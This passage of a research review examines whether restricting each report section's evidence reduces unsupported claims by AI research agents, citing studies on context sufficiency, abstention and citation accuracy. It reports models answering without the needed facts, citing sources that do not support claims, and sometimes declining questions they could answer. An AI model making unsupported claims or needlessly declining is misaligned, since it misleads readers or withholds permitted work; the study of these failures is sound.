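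None of Eliav's models invented an absent fact at any length, in 5,760 answers. This is somewhat less evidence than it appears, because the answers came from repeating only 120 absent-fact questions, 20 at each of six lengths, with different models and text formats. Still, at the rates Roig measured for most models, even 120 questions would have produced some inventions.

The models seldom accepted a false premise either, doing so 19 times in the whole study. Instead, they declined to judge the false figure more often as the text grew, as the table shows.

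| Model | 2,000 tokens | 64,000 | 128,000 | 256,000 | 512,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 70.4% | 89.6% | not run | not run |
| Qwen 27B | 0.8% | 12.5% | 36.2% | not run | not run |
| Qwen 35B | 3.8% | 8.8% | 15.4% | not run | not run |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.4% | 0.4% | 4.2% | 35.0% | 25.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15.4% | 31.7% | 21.7% | 57.9% | 78.8% |

Recall also fell, but only at longer context lengths. All five models answered at least 98% of recall questions correctly up to 64,000 tokens. At 512,000 tokens, Sonnet 5 answered between 67% and 87% correctly, depending on how Eliav formatted the text. In one of the formats with the lowest score, three quarters of its wrong answers were statements that it had insufficient information.

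Eliav warns that the zero for invention may be misleading, because a model that declined every question would also get a perfect score on absent-fact questions. The recall results make such blanket refusal unlikely in most cases. At 64,000 tokens, Haiku declined 70% of the false-premise questions but answered almost every recall question. The concern matters more for Haiku at 128,000 tokens, where its recall fell to 38% in one of the four formats.

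The two studies probably disagree partly because Eliav's models were newer, but the questions also differed. Every solar system in Eliav's encyclopedia has the same set of attributes, so a fact missing for one system is presumably missing for all of them, and a model can't copy it from another system's entry. In Roig's leases, a clause missing from one document often appears in others. If many of the wrong answers Roig counted came from copying similar documents, Eliav's test would not have detected these errors.

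A long context thus made it harder for these five models to use evidence but did not make them invent any. A report-writing model that behaved the same way would omit more of what its sources say, or wrongly state that they don't cover something. Restricting its context could reduce both errors, but neither error would add claims found in no source.

### The right document among similar ones

In November 2026, the AI company Seekr published a direct test of borrowing. *Study finds AI can use wrong document despite retrieval* (Sugue, 2026) reports that Seekr asked Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B 80 questions about the US Treasury's financial statements. It first gave each model only the statement with the answer, then added similar statements from other years.

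| Model | Correct statement only | With statements from other years | Questions lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76 of 80 (95.0%) | 68 of 80 (85.0%) | 8 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 74 of 80 (92.5%) | 70 of 80 (87.5%) | 4 |

The numbers are small, and the Qwen result could easily be chance. If the extra statements had no real effect and exactly four of Qwen's answers changed between right and wrong, all four would change in the same direction one time in eight. For eight answers, the chance is one in 128. The evidence for a real effect may be weaker than these figures suggest, because some answers may have gone from wrong to right while more went the other way.

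Seekr attributes the losses to models answering from the wrong year's statement, based on a method that tracks which source shaped each answer. The company has an interest in this conclusion because its product includes a feature, described on the *Source tracing* page of its documentation, that traces retrieved passages back to their place in the original document. Both models also date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at telling the years' statements apart.

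Even so, restricted writing is meant to prevent this kind of error. In the bus report, two editions of the same price list would create the same risk. Removing the older edition from the cost section would eliminate it, unless the section has to describe how prices have changed.

But a person or a system has to choose the right edition. When Seekr let a search system select from all the statements, the models were right on only 37.1% and 30.4% of the questions they answered, mostly because the search had picked the wrong record. Picking the wrong record did far more harm than leaving similar statements in.

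### Documents without the answer

The Russian company Yandex found a related problem after training a model to handle long inputs, largely with questions about supplied documents. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that the model had begun to rely too heavily on whatever documents it received.

To measure this, they asked factual questions that the model could answer from memory, with and without distractors, which were documents on related subjects that didn't contain the answer. Adding distractors reduced the model's scores by 30–40% in relative terms, so a model that had answered 60% of the questions correctly would answer 36–42%. After the developers added training examples with irrelevant documents, the drop was 10%, which would leave that model at 54%.

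The set-up may exaggerate the effect. Before each question, the model saw four worked examples. In the version with distractors, each example came with documents that contained its answer, which suggested that the next answer would be in the documents too. The model was also a base model, not yet trained to follow instructions.

The Yandex experiment measured the loss of accuracy and did not separately count made-up answers. A model that declined to answer because the documents did not contain the answer would lose as many points as one that took a wrong name from them, although declining would often be right for a report writer. The experiment does show that documents without an answer can stop a model from giving a correct answer it would give without them, and that training can remove most of the effect.

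### From single questions to the claims in a report

Systems that write longer answers make many unsupported claims. *DeepTRACE* audited public search engines and research agents built on models such as GPT-5 and Gemini, and found that large fractions of their statements had no support in the sources they listed. Eliav's models, by contrast, invented nothing in 5,760 answers. The two sets of systems differ in too many ways for a direct comparison, but the contrast suggests that tests with short questions fail to detect many unsupported claims.

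One reason is that Roig and Eliav both used made-up worlds so that models couldn't know the answers from training. This makes the scoring reliable, but it removes a major source of unsupported claims, which is the model's memory of its training data. A model has read a great deal about buses and can easily supply a lifespan of fifteen years, but it has read nothing about Eliav's guilds. Claude Haiku 4.5 invented nothing about Eliav's encyclopedia, yet in *When the Knowledge Runs Out* the same model often made unsupported claims until researchers told it to stay within its material.

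That instruction worked when there were few others, but the instructions for a report usually also cover structure, length, style and citation. In another part of the July study, Eliav asked for a short essay that followed between 10 and 160 rules. Sonnet 5 satisfied every rule in 94% of essays with 10 rules, 24% with 40, and none with 80. It may still have followed each rule most of the time, because a model that did so 95% of the time would satisfy all 80 in fewer than 2% of essays. But a model that broke the rule against unsupported claims once in 20 sentences would still leave several such claims in every section.

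Direct questions can also make models look worse than they would be in a report. A model asked for a tenant's rent has to give a figure or say that it can't, whereas the writer of the cost section can leave lifespan out. Summarizing several documents is closer to writing a report because it doesn't require any particular fact. In the summaries that Slobodkin and colleagues compared, surplus text did not appear to reduce faithfulness, although differences in citation length make that comparison uncertain.

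Models may also fail to use a fact that they can report when asked. In *Reading Is Not Using*, Liu (2026) gave models a company's disclosure of a risk and asked for investment judgments, while increasing the unrelated text from 2,000 to 128,000 tokens. The models could still report the disclosure accurately when asked, but its influence on their judgments fell until it was indistinguishable from noise. With more capable models, this took more unrelated text. Restating the disclosure in a structured form next to the decision restored its influence. Similarly, a writer with all twelve bus sources might answer correctly that range falls by a third in January, then recommend a fleet size that ignores it. Liu also found that splitting the text into chunks and summarising each one lost relevant information, so shortening the context is not enough alone.

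A fabrication rate is therefore more useful for choosing a model than for predicting how many invented claims a report will contain. The number also depends on how often the writer wants a fact that its context doesn't provide. If a report has G such gaps and the model fills each one with an invention at rate f, the expected number of inventions is

G × f.

The tests measure f, but their questions fix G. Restricting the context may lower f, but it can raise G, because a fact that was in source 11 becomes a gap for a writer that receives only sources 1 to 4. For Qwen3 Next, cutting the context from 128,000 tokens to 32,000 lowered f from 7.99% to 7.04%, and an increase of about 13% in the number of gaps would cancel that benefit. For GLM 4.6, cutting it from 200,000 tokens to 32,000 lowered f to about a tenth of its previous value, so restriction would reduce inventions unless it created nearly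 ten times as many gaps.

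## What happens when the assigned evidence is incomplete or wrong

Suppose the cost section of the bus report has to give the price of the grid connection, but the planner assigned source 11, which contains it, only to the charging section. The writer can leave the price out, state that it has no figure, ask for another source, or supply a number anyway. That number might come from memory or from a bad inference, such as treating the price of a charger in source 4 as the price of the whole connection. Either way the claim is unsupported, and restriction helped cause it, because a writer with all twelve sources could have read the real figure.

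### Sufficient context

In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) define a context as sufficient for a question if and only if some answer is plausible given the information in the context. The answer doesn't have to be true, so a false document can make a context sufficient, and a judge can apply the definition without knowing the right answer. A context can be on topic and still be insufficient. If the question is which country Ali lives in, a context that places Ali in Paris is insufficient because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding a sentence about Ali taking a train from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient.

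Joren and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro label contexts as sufficient or insufficient to answer a question. Its labels matched people's on 93% of 115 deliberately difficult cases. They then used it on three sets of questions, with up to 6,000 tokens of sources per question, and sorted models' answers into correct, wrong and declined. In one set, Gemini labeled the context insufficient for 55.4% of the questions.

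Adding sources made the models decline less often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of questions without sources and 52% with them. GPT-4o went from 34.4% to 31.2%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro from 100% to 18.6%. Some of this drop was appropriate, since many of the sources contained the answer. But when the context was insufficient, the models still gave many wrong answers. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (Chen, Hua and Xiao, 2026) quotes a more worrying figure from the same study, in which wrong answers rose from 10.2% with no context to 66.1% with insufficient context. The questions with insufficient context may also have been harder, which would exaggerate the rise. Even so, it suggests that a few documents on the right subject can make a model more willing to guess than no documents.

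The models also answered 35% to 62% of questions correctly despite insufficient context. Some of these answers were lucky guesses on yes-or-no questions, and others combined a fact from the context with one from memory. Joren and colleagues conclude that a system shouldn't always decline to answer when the context is insufficient, because it would lose these correct answers. That is sensible for a chatbot, but in a cited report a correct answer from memory is still an unsupported claim.

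### Half the evidence

These models date from 2024, and the questions with sufficient context were different from the ones without it. In *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) removed that difference by giving models each question twice, once with sufficient context and once with the key information in that context replaced, deleted or blurred. They told the models to answer only from the context and otherwise to reply that they didn't know. They tested 27 models, 12 of them both with and without reasoning, for 39 set-ups in total. By their count, 35 of the 39 answered when the needed fact was missing more often than they declined when it was present. The table gives averages for five of them.

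| Model | Answered without the needed fact | Declined with the needed fact |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 32.6% | 7.7% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 23.0% | 7.5% |
| Qwen3.6 27B, reasoning off | 27.9% | 6.4% |
| Qwen3.6 27B, reasoning on | 56.6% | 2.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 12.2% | 48.4% |

Reasoning made the problem worse for 10 of the 12 models, although it helps models reconcile conflicting documents. Zhang and colleagues suspect that training that rewards only correct answers is partly to blame. They also found that larger models in most families were more likely to give the right answer when the context lacked it, so they were answering from memory. The best set-up, Qwen3.5 9B with reasoning on, handled only 64.4% of questions correctly both ways, answering when the context contained the fact and declining when it didn't.

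A model seems much more likely to answer when some of the needed evidence remains in the context than when none does. When Zhang and colleagues replaced one of the several facts each question required with an irrelevant one, Llama 3.1 8B still answered 56.6% of the questions. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (Setiawan, 2026) tested the same model on similar questions, but replaced every passage containing a needed fact with related passages that lacked the answer. Told to decline if the context was insufficient, the model answered fewer than 1% of the questions. Setiawan also made it choose explicitly between answering and declining, which probably helped it decline, but the gap seems too large for that to be the whole explanation.

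Sections with the wrong subset will usually be in that position. A section comparing the January running costs of diesel and electric buses might have the running costs from source 2 but not the winter trial from source 6. The writer then has most of the comparison and only needs to supply one number.

The largest of these models has 70 billion parameters, and the leading commercial models may behave differently. The nearest figures for them come from AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall by the firm Artificial Analysis. Its "hallucination rate" is how often a model guesses instead of declining, among the questions it fails to answer correctly. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026) put the rate at 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026) gave 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. A model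 with a lower rate does not necessarily know more. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* lists Argon with the lowest hallucination rate, but Claude Fable 5.1 with the most correct answers, 68%.

The test supplies no documents, so a model that guesses freely in it might still refrain from guessing when told to stay within its sources. But the range from 4% to 59% is consistent with the large differences between models in Roig's tests.

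Research agents differ just as widely. In *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026) changed a detail, such as a date, in each of 25 answerable questions so that no answer fitted. Gemini's agent correctly rejected none of the altered questions, OpenAI's rejected seven and Salesforce's rejected 20. Salesforce's agent also failed all 25 answerable questions, so its high rejection rate was of little use.

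### When restriction stops helping

A simple calculation shows how accurate the assignment has to be. All the rates in it are invented. Suppose that a writer with all the evidence in view makes an unsupported claim for 10% of the points its outline asks for. With the right subset, it does so for only 5%. When the subset lacks the source for a point, it makes an unsupported claim 45% of the time and otherwise leaves the point out. If q is the share of points whose source is missing from the subset, the restricted writer's overall rate is

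(1 − q) × 5% + q × 45%.

This reaches 10% when q is 5/40, or 12.5%. Restriction therefore stops helping once one point in eight needs an unassigned source. In general, if a is the rate with all the evidence, r the rate with the right subset and m the rate when the needed source is missing, the break-even share is

q* = (a − r) / (m − r).

In a report with 80 points, the writer with all the evidence would make 72 supported claims and 8 unsupported ones. At the break-even share, the restricted writer would lack the source for 10 points. It would make 4.5 unsupported claims on those 10 points and 3.5 on the other 70, for the same total of 8. But it would make only 66.5 supported claims, because it would leave out 5.5 points. Its unsupported claims would therefore be 10.7% of the claims it writes, compared with 10% for the writer with all the evidence. By that measure, restriction stops helping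 a little earlier, when the source is missing for about one point in nine.

The result depends heavily on the rates. If a better model brought a down to 6%, restriction would stop helping once one point in 40 lacked its source. If an instruction brought m down to 15%, restriction would help until half the points lacked their source, but by then the report would have lost much of its content. If m is no higher than a, restriction can't increase the number of unsupported claims.

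The keyword search that selected documents for GPT-4.1 gives a sense of realistic values of q. It missed a needed paragraph for 21% of questions when it chose 16 documents, and for 7% when it chose 192. With the invented rates, choosing 16 documents would do more harm than good, while choosing 192 would still help. A planner that has read the sources might do better than a keyword search. A developer could measure q directly by taking a finished report, finding the source for each point, and checking whether the section that needed the source had it.

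### Errors made before the writing starts

The calculation assumes that the evidence a section does receive is accurate. But research agents often pass the writer notes instead of the original pages. If the note on source 6 omits that the loss of range came from a single January trial, a writer with only that note will overstate the finding. This error is harder to catch than missing evidence, because the context looks sufficient and the writer has no reason to decline to make the claim. A checker that compares the report with the notes will also approve it.

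Zhan and colleagues traced such errors through six commercial and open-source agents. They reconstructed each agent's plans, searches and intermediate summaries, split them into single claims and planned actions, and compared the claims with the pages the agent had retrieved. Depending on the agent, 10% to 15% of claims had no support in those pages, and another 7% to 21% cited the wrong page. They then linked each error to any earlier error that could have caused it. For the Gemini and OpenAI agents, more than 57% of the errors that led to others occurred in the first third of the work. When agents got short-answer questions wrong, the earliest mistake was often an unsupported claim in an intermediate summary.

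But fewer than 2% of the agents' planned actions were based on an earlier false claim, so these errors seldom misdirected the research. That figure doesn't show how many false claims passed from summaries into reports. The links between errors are also uncertain, because they rely partly on an automatic test of whether one statement follows from another, and a model can independently make the same mistake twice. Zhan and colleagues selected or altered the 100 tasks to provoke errors, so ordinary error rates are probably lower.

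Even a low rate of faulty notes could cancel the benefit of restriction. To continue with invented numbers, suppose 4% of notes are wrong and the restricted writer still adds its own unsupported claims 5% of the time. With the right subset, its rate of unsupported claims is then 1 − 0.96 × 0.95, or 8.8%. If a writer that reads all the original pages has a rate of 10%, the restricted writer would lose its advantage once about one point in 30 needed an unassigned source.

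This is an argument against notes, because a writer with notes on all twelve sources would inherit the same mistakes. Restricted systems can avoid most of them by giving the writer quotations, as VeriTrace does. A quotation can still mislead if whoever chose it cut too much. *From Ranked Documents to Reliable Contexts* (Zhong, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in Baidu's search engine. One model picked useful passages from each document separately, and another then organised them. The first sometimes discarded a passage that looked unimportant alone but mattered alongside another document, and the second couldn't recover it. When a single model did both jobs, the share of answers that passed an automatic assessment rose by 1.5 percentage points. This small gain supports choosing evidence by comparing documents rather than judging each one alone.

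### Contradictions divided between sections

If the cost section's subset includes the manufacturer's brochure but not the winter trial, the section could calculate how many buses the city needs from the brochure's range of 300 kilometres instead of the 200 measured in the trial. The claim would have a source and a correct citation, so neither a count of unsupported claims nor FACT would detect the mistake. Restriction can therefore make a report less accurate without changing its measured error rate.

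Setiawan tested three small models, of 3.8 to 8 billion parameters, in this position. In one example, the question asked who sang a song, and a passage gave the answer, Tami Lynn. Setiawan changed the name to Anne Archer throughout the passage and put it among four others that didn't mention the answer. Nothing in the context contradicted the false name, just as nothing in the cost section's subset contradicts the brochure. Setiawan told the models to decline if the context was insufficient, and they almost always did when the evidence was missing. When the context included a false passage, they answered 41.6% of the questions, and 63% of those answers repeated the false name or value.

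Telling the models to reason about whether the context was sufficient lowered the rate only to 37.8%, which is unsurprising because the context was sufficient by Joren and colleagues' definition. Setiawan also had each model answer from memory and decline if the two answers disagreed. This lowered the rate to 13.3%, but the share of questions with good evidence that the models answered fell from 79.3% to 33.4%. At least for small models, checking against memory is a poor substitute for a source that would have settled the question.

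Zhong and colleagues describe a real page, dated 14 August 2026, which reports that Luckin Coffee has signed the skier Eileen Gu as a brand ambassador. The news is from 2021, and the endorsement has ended. A 2024 page naming the actress Liu Yifei as ambassador was still correct in August 2026. A model writing a section from only the newer page would name the wrong person and cite a source that looks current. Baidu's system avoided this error by searching for when each announcement applied.

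A model with both sources in its context can detect a contradiction between them, but may not. *LIT-RAGBench* (2026) gave models contradictory evidence. Claude Sonnet 4 detected the inconsistency every time, while many other models relied on one source without comparing it with the rest. Claude Sonnet 4 also had the highest rate of declining questions it had enough information to answer, at 25.9%, so its detection rate may partly reflect a general tendency to decline.

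Seeing all the evidence can even make a false claim more convincing. In another of Zhong and colleagues' cases, many web pages attributed the same opinion of Wuyi University to the Chinese education adviser Zhang Xuefeng. None could be traced to a verifiable statement, but Baidu's claim checker can mistake their agreement for confirmation. A writer with all the pages in its context could make the same mistake. Dividing the pages among sections wouldn't help, since each writer would still have a page with the false claim. In cases like this, the system has to find out whether the pages have independent evidence or were copied from one another.

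### Asking for more, overlapping subsets and leaving gaps

Models often fail to detect gaps in their evidence, which weakens the reply from advocates of restriction that a model can request more. The writer of the cost section, for example, can request a missing price for the grid connection only if it detects that the price is missing. Chen and colleagues instructed 12 small and medium-sized models to reply "unanswerable" when the documents lacked the answer, but the models still answered between 40.0% and 99.3% of such questions.

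Chen and colleagues therefore built a separate checker, RINSE, which processes the question and the passages before the writer does. It combines three scores: whether the passages cover every part of the question, whether any passage offers an answer, and whether a small language model rates the passages as sufficient when taken together. Given a sufficient and an insufficient version of the same case, RINSE scored the sufficient one higher 83.7% of the time, compared with 78.4% for a leading commercial model and 50% for chance. RINSE takes about 36.5 milliseconds per question, so a system could run it on every point in an outline and search again where the score is low. However, it would have to judge each point without a second version for comparison, which is harder than ranking a pair.

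A system can also look for gaps after writing. Zhong and colleagues describe a process in which a model assesses an answer, searches for whatever is missing, has the answer rewritten, and keeps the best version. They don't report how much the extra searches contribute on their own. Both approaches find missing evidence more easily than hidden contradictions. For example, a check on the cost section would stop once it found a figure for range, unless it also looked for evidence against the figure, as some evidence gates do.

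Overlapping subsets deal with both problems by giving a source to every section that might need it, and WebWeaver's outlines allow this. Source 6, for example, would go to any section that uses a figure for range. This works best if the planner sorts evidence by the facts it contains rather than by each document's general subject. Baidu's organiser does something similar. For a question about a pension built up in three Chinese cities, it split the rules in four official documents into one group on where to claim and another on combining contribution records. Adding the organiser raised the share of answers that passed the automatic assessment by 1.8 points.

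Overlap makes each context longer, but it is probably worthwhile for large models, whose performance suffers little from a moderate amount of extra text. In the invented example, halving q from 20% to 10% would lower the restricted writer's rate from 13% to 9%, even if nothing else changed.

The simplest remedy is to let the model say when the evidence is missing. In *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, one sentence telling models to say so when the material didn't cover part of a question nearly eliminated invented answers to those parts. However, the parts rested on separate facts, so a missing one was easier to recognise than a missing half of a comparison. The instruction was also less effective against exaggeration. For example, the material said that most degree programmes require a test score of 6.5, but a model wrote that the required score is 6.5. With the instruction, a stronger judge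 found additions or exaggerations of this kind in answers to 17% of the parts that the material covered for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 19% for Llama 3.1 8B. The original judge had found 2% and 8%.

Training can make a model better at recognising when its context lacks a needed fact, but the result depends on the choice of examples. Zhang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on questions that each appeared with both a sufficient and an insufficient context. On questions requiring several facts, the share it answered when a needed fact was missing fell from 56.6% to 18.1%, while the share it declined when the context was sufficient rose only from 6.5% to 10.6%. In another version of the training set, all the answerable examples required several facts and all the unanswerable ones required a single fact. The model trained on this set apparently learned to decide by the type of question, and it answered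 63.4% of the multi-fact questions that it should have declined.

Reporting a gap also helps the rest of the system if the writer says that the information is missing from its own assigned sources. An editor or a search over all twelve sources can then find the price of the grid connection in source 11 and add it before the report is finished.

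## Experiments that compare restricted writing with whole-evidence writing

Li and colleagues, who developed WebWeaver, tested restriction by having Claude Sonnet 4, a model from May 2025, write in two ways from the same stored extracts, which averaged about 67,000 tokens per report. One writer's context contained the outline, the earlier sections and only the current section's extracts. The other had every extract in its context and also wrote in several steps.

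### WebWeaver's two writers

Li and colleagues used DeepResearch Bench and DeepResearchGym, a second set of 100 questions that come from real web searches. On DeepResearchGym, GPT-4.1-mini grades each report out of ten on six qualities, and the published scores are scaled to 100.

| Test | Measure | All extracts in context | Only the section's extracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepResearch Bench | Citation accuracy | 86.73% | 92.13% |
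| DeepResearch Bench | RACE, overall | 46.02 | 50.48 |
| DeepResearch Bench | RACE, insight | 42.72 | 49.47 |
| DeepResearch Bench | RACE, readability | 43.82 | 49.72 |
| DeepResearchGym | Support | 90.95 | 98.69 |
| DeepResearchGym | Clarity | 84.52 | 90.37 |
| DeepResearchGym | Depth | 98.81 | 99.96 |

The restricted writer did better on every measure, including those not shown. The share of citations that failed the check fell from 13.3% to 7.9%, a reduction of 41%. In their September 2025 preprint, Li and colleagues reported a citation accuracy of 93.37% for the restricted writer, which would be half the other writer's failure rate. The later figures, published at ICLR in 2026, are averages of three runs. The other writer's figures are the same in both versions, so they probably come from a single run.

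### What could explain the gain

The gain in citation accuracy is probably not due to chance. The two writers differ by 5.4 points, while the restricted writer's accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.7 points over three runs.

Errors by the judge model are also unlikely to explain the whole gap. If the judge made mistakes at the rates that Du and colleagues measured for FACT, the true figures would be about 89.5% and 95.6%, a slightly larger gap. To create the whole gap, the judge would have had to accept about 59% of the restricted writer's unsupported citations but only 8% of the other writer's. This is possible, because some models were that lenient with legal citations that were on topic but made a different point. But the writer with all the extracts presumably made some errors of that kind too.

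The measure leaves more room for doubt because FACT excludes uncited statements, and the published comparison doesn't show whether the restricted writer left more of its doubtful claims uncited.

The restricted reports were also substantially longer, at about 26,000 tokens. They averaged 217 supported citations, which at 92.13% accuracy implies about 19 unsupported ones. A report from the other writer with 140 cited statements would have contained the same number of unsupported citations. A reader who has to find and correct them all might therefore not prefer the restricted report, even though a smaller proportion of its citations are unsupported.

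Length could also affect the error rate. A longer report has room for specific details, such as a price or a date, which are easy to match to a page, while a shorter one has to combine details into general statements that a single page may not support. If so, some of the gain came from the restricted writer's more detailed text, although the restriction may have caused the extra detail. Li and colleagues argue that a more focused context lets the model write more about each subject.

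Another problem is that the two writers may have differed in more than their evidence. WebWeaver's writer follows the outline's links to the right extracts and reasons about them before writing each section. Li and colleagues compare the other writer's procedure to LongWriter, an earlier system that plans a text and then writes it in steps, but they don't mention a similar reasoning stage. Directing the other writer to the right extracts without removing the rest might have given much of the same benefit, but Li and colleagues didn't test this.

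The gain of almost eight points in support is weaker evidence than the gain in citation accuracy, because the support score is an overall mark for how well a report backs its claims rather than a share of claims that a judge checked against their sources. Wonnink (2026), in *Improving Completeness in Deep Research Agents through Targeted Enrichment*, tested a research agent that cited sources for 99% of its factual claims and averaged 85% for how well the citations supported them. Its support mark was only 6.79 out of 10, which Wonnink, after reading the reports, attributed to sources that the judge considered not authoritative enough.

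The two writers' support scores may also cover different questions. If the judge gives whole-number marks out of ten, an average over 100 reports, scaled to 100, can have at most one decimal place. All six scores for the writer with every extract have two decimal places, and they exactly match possible averages over 42 reports, so some questions may be missing from that writer's scores. If those questions were harder or easier than the rest, their absence would account for some of the difference between the two writers.

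Access to earlier sections probably doesn't explain why the restricted writer did better, since the other writer also worked in steps. By the last section, though, the outline and earlier text came to about 31,000 tokens, so the restricted writer still had a fairly long context. The result therefore supports removing source extracts while keeping the draft. It provides little evidence about systems such as SearchArt, whose writers have no access to one another's chapters, and the gain in readability in particular might not carry over to them.

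The tested model is older, so the gain may be smaller today. Several newer models lose little accuracy when their context holds a moderate amount of surplus text, and a model that makes fewer errors when it sees all the evidence has less to gain from restriction. Nobody has published the same comparison with a leading model from late 2026, so the size of the remaining gain is unknown.

Restriction probably improved WebWeaver's citations, because a five-point gap is hard to explain by chance or by the judge. It is much less certain how much of the gap came from removing the surplus extracts rather than from better directions to the right ones. No human evaluation has compared the restricted and whole-evidence writers. Three doctoral students judged WebWeaver's reports only against those of Gemini's research agent, on 15 questions, and preferred WebWeaver's for support 76% of the time.

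### The same restriction with other models

Li and colleagues also ran WebWeaver with three other models. All of them wrote from assigned extracts in the same way, yet their citation accuracy ranged from 25% to 92%.

| Model | Citation accuracy | Supported citations per report | RACE, overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 25.29% | 22 | 45.78 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 67.03% | 67 | 47.71 |
| Qwen3-235B | 75.72% | 153 | 50.80 |
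| Claude Sonnet 4 | 92.13% | 217 | 50.48 |

Switching models changed the rate of failed citations far more than restricting Claude's context did. Qwen3-30B's reports had roughly 88 cited statements each, and about 66 of them failed the check, even though the writer had only one section's extracts at a time. RACE scores barely reflected these failures. Qwen3-30B scored less than five points below Claude overall, and Qwen3-235B scored slightly above Claude even though its citations failed more than three times as often.

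Fine-tuning, or further training on examples, largely fixed Qwen3-30B's citations. Li and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 run WebWeaver on other questions and kept the runs that finished and followed the required format, which gave them about 3,300 examples of planning and 3,100 of writing. Fine-tuning on these examples raised Qwen3-30B's citation accuracy to 85.90%, but raised its RACE score only to 48.11.

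Li and colleagues attribute the low starting point to the difficulty models of this size have with long sequences of tool calls. Such a model might request the wrong extracts, or attach the wrong identifier to a sentence that an extract does support. Many of the 66 failures could therefore be citation mistakes rather than invented claims. The planner could also have caused failures by linking the wrong extracts to a section, leaving the writer without the evidence it needed. The fine-tuning covered both planning and writing, so it doesn't show which caused the failures.

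Li and colleagues did not test Qwen3-30B with all the extracts in its context, so restriction may still have helped it. But restriction alone was not enough to produce well-supported text. The fine-tuned model, with restriction, scored just below the 86.73% that Claude reached with all the extracts in its context.

The WebWeaver paper also compares WebWeaver with a simpler agent that used the same Qwen3-235B model and the same search tools. The simpler agent alternates between reasoning and acting, and keeps all its earlier steps in its context. On DeepResearchGym, its clarity score was almost the same as WebWeaver's (89.49 against 89.71), but its support score was much lower (62.32 against 96.70). The support gap is much bigger than the one between the two Claude writers, but it also has more possible causes, because the simpler agent lacked WebWeaver's separate planner, evolving outline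 and store of extracts.

### One section per session in FS-Researcher

A second system, described in *FS-Researcher* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), provides a test of writing by section but not of assigned evidence. The system keeps its research in ordinary files. One agent searches the web, saves the pages and writes notes, each with a citation to a saved page. Another agent then writes the report from those notes and can't search the web.

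Zhu and colleagues found in early versions that a report written in a single call tended to read like a list of facts, with little explanation or analysis. They changed the writer to draft an outline in its first session and one section in each later session. It checks each section against a list of questions, including whether any claim lacks a citation, and rewrites it if necessary. After finishing all the sections, it reviews the whole report and can reopen any section with a fault.

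To test the change, they had GPT-5 write reports in a single call from the same notes. The RACE score fell from 52.76 to 47.63. Insight fell by 8.8 points, comprehensiveness by 4.9 and readability by 4.8. Instruction-following fell by only 1.6, which they say is because the single-call reports still covered most of what the task asked for.

This ablation measured quality rather than support, so it can't show whether writing by section reduced unsupported claims. It is also weak evidence about restriction, because nobody assigned notes to sections. The writer opens whichever files it needs, and in the bus report it could look up the winter trial while writing about costs. The version that wrote in a single call also left out the section-by-section reviews, which might explain much of the fall in quality.

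The number of reports in the test is unclear. Zhu and colleagues state that they ran their analyses on ten randomly chosen questions, but the score they give for the full system equals its average over all 100. If the single-call version answered only ten, the two scores come from different sets of questions.

In another ablation, one agent did both the research and the writing, and the score fell to 42.41, a drop twice as large. Zhu and colleagues suggest that an agent that writes while still searching reaches conclusions too early and has too little room for either job. This result supports separating research from writing, which LangChain's agent also does, more than it supports dividing the evidence among sections.

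Their main results include citation accuracy, and writing by section did not guarantee a high score. Accuracy was 78% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, 76% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 60% with GPT-5. They attribute GPT-5's low score to its frequent grouping of several citations at the end of a paragraph, which makes it hard to match each statement to its source. LangChain's agent, which writes the whole report in one call, is listed at only 35% with GPT-5, with about a fifth as many supported citations. The two systems differ in too many ways to attribute this gap to writing by section.

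*Structure-Guided Memory Consolidation* measured citations in an experiment on literature reviews. The experiment removed one stage of a system that writes reviews of about 8,000 tokens, so the system drafted the text after a single round of extracting material from papers.

*Structure-Guided Memory Consolidation for Mitigating Compounding Errors in Literature Review Generation* (2025) reports that this change sharply reduced citation precision and content relevance. But the change affected how often the system went back to the papers, not how much it had in context at once. Returning to the evidence repeatedly may be part of what helps WebWeaver and FS-Researcher too, and a writer could do that with all its sources in context.

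### Short answers at TREC 2025

The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), run with the US standards institute NIST, sets tasks for research teams and scores their systems. Two relevant 2025 tracks involved cited text. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) describes one with 105 questions and answers of up to 400 words. In one version of the task, every team received the same ranked passages. The other track, described in *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (2026), required reports based on a fixed document collection and tested whether a citation supported each claim. Each report request described a problem and the user.

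A fixed set of passages is well suited to comparing restricted and whole-evidence writing, but none of the three teams below made that comparison. Their results give only indirect evidence of how the two compare, and the texts they studied were far shorter than a research report.

Dietz, Li and colleagues, in *HLTCOE Evaluation Team at TREC 2025*, used the tightest restriction. Their system drew up the questions the report should answer, then split the documents into 1,000-character chunks. A model searched one chunk at a time for a sentence that answered one question, and rewrote that sentence concisely. A program assembled the report from the sentences in which the model was most confident.

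In the RAGTIME track, this system had a support score of 0.778 when it did no further checking, almost the same as the median of 0.772 for all submissions. Limiting each sentence to about a paragraph of evidence gave no visible advantage over other teams' methods. However, the model wasn't working at its best, because a mistake in the software set-up meant it received the names and descriptions of the fields it had to fill in, but no instructions.

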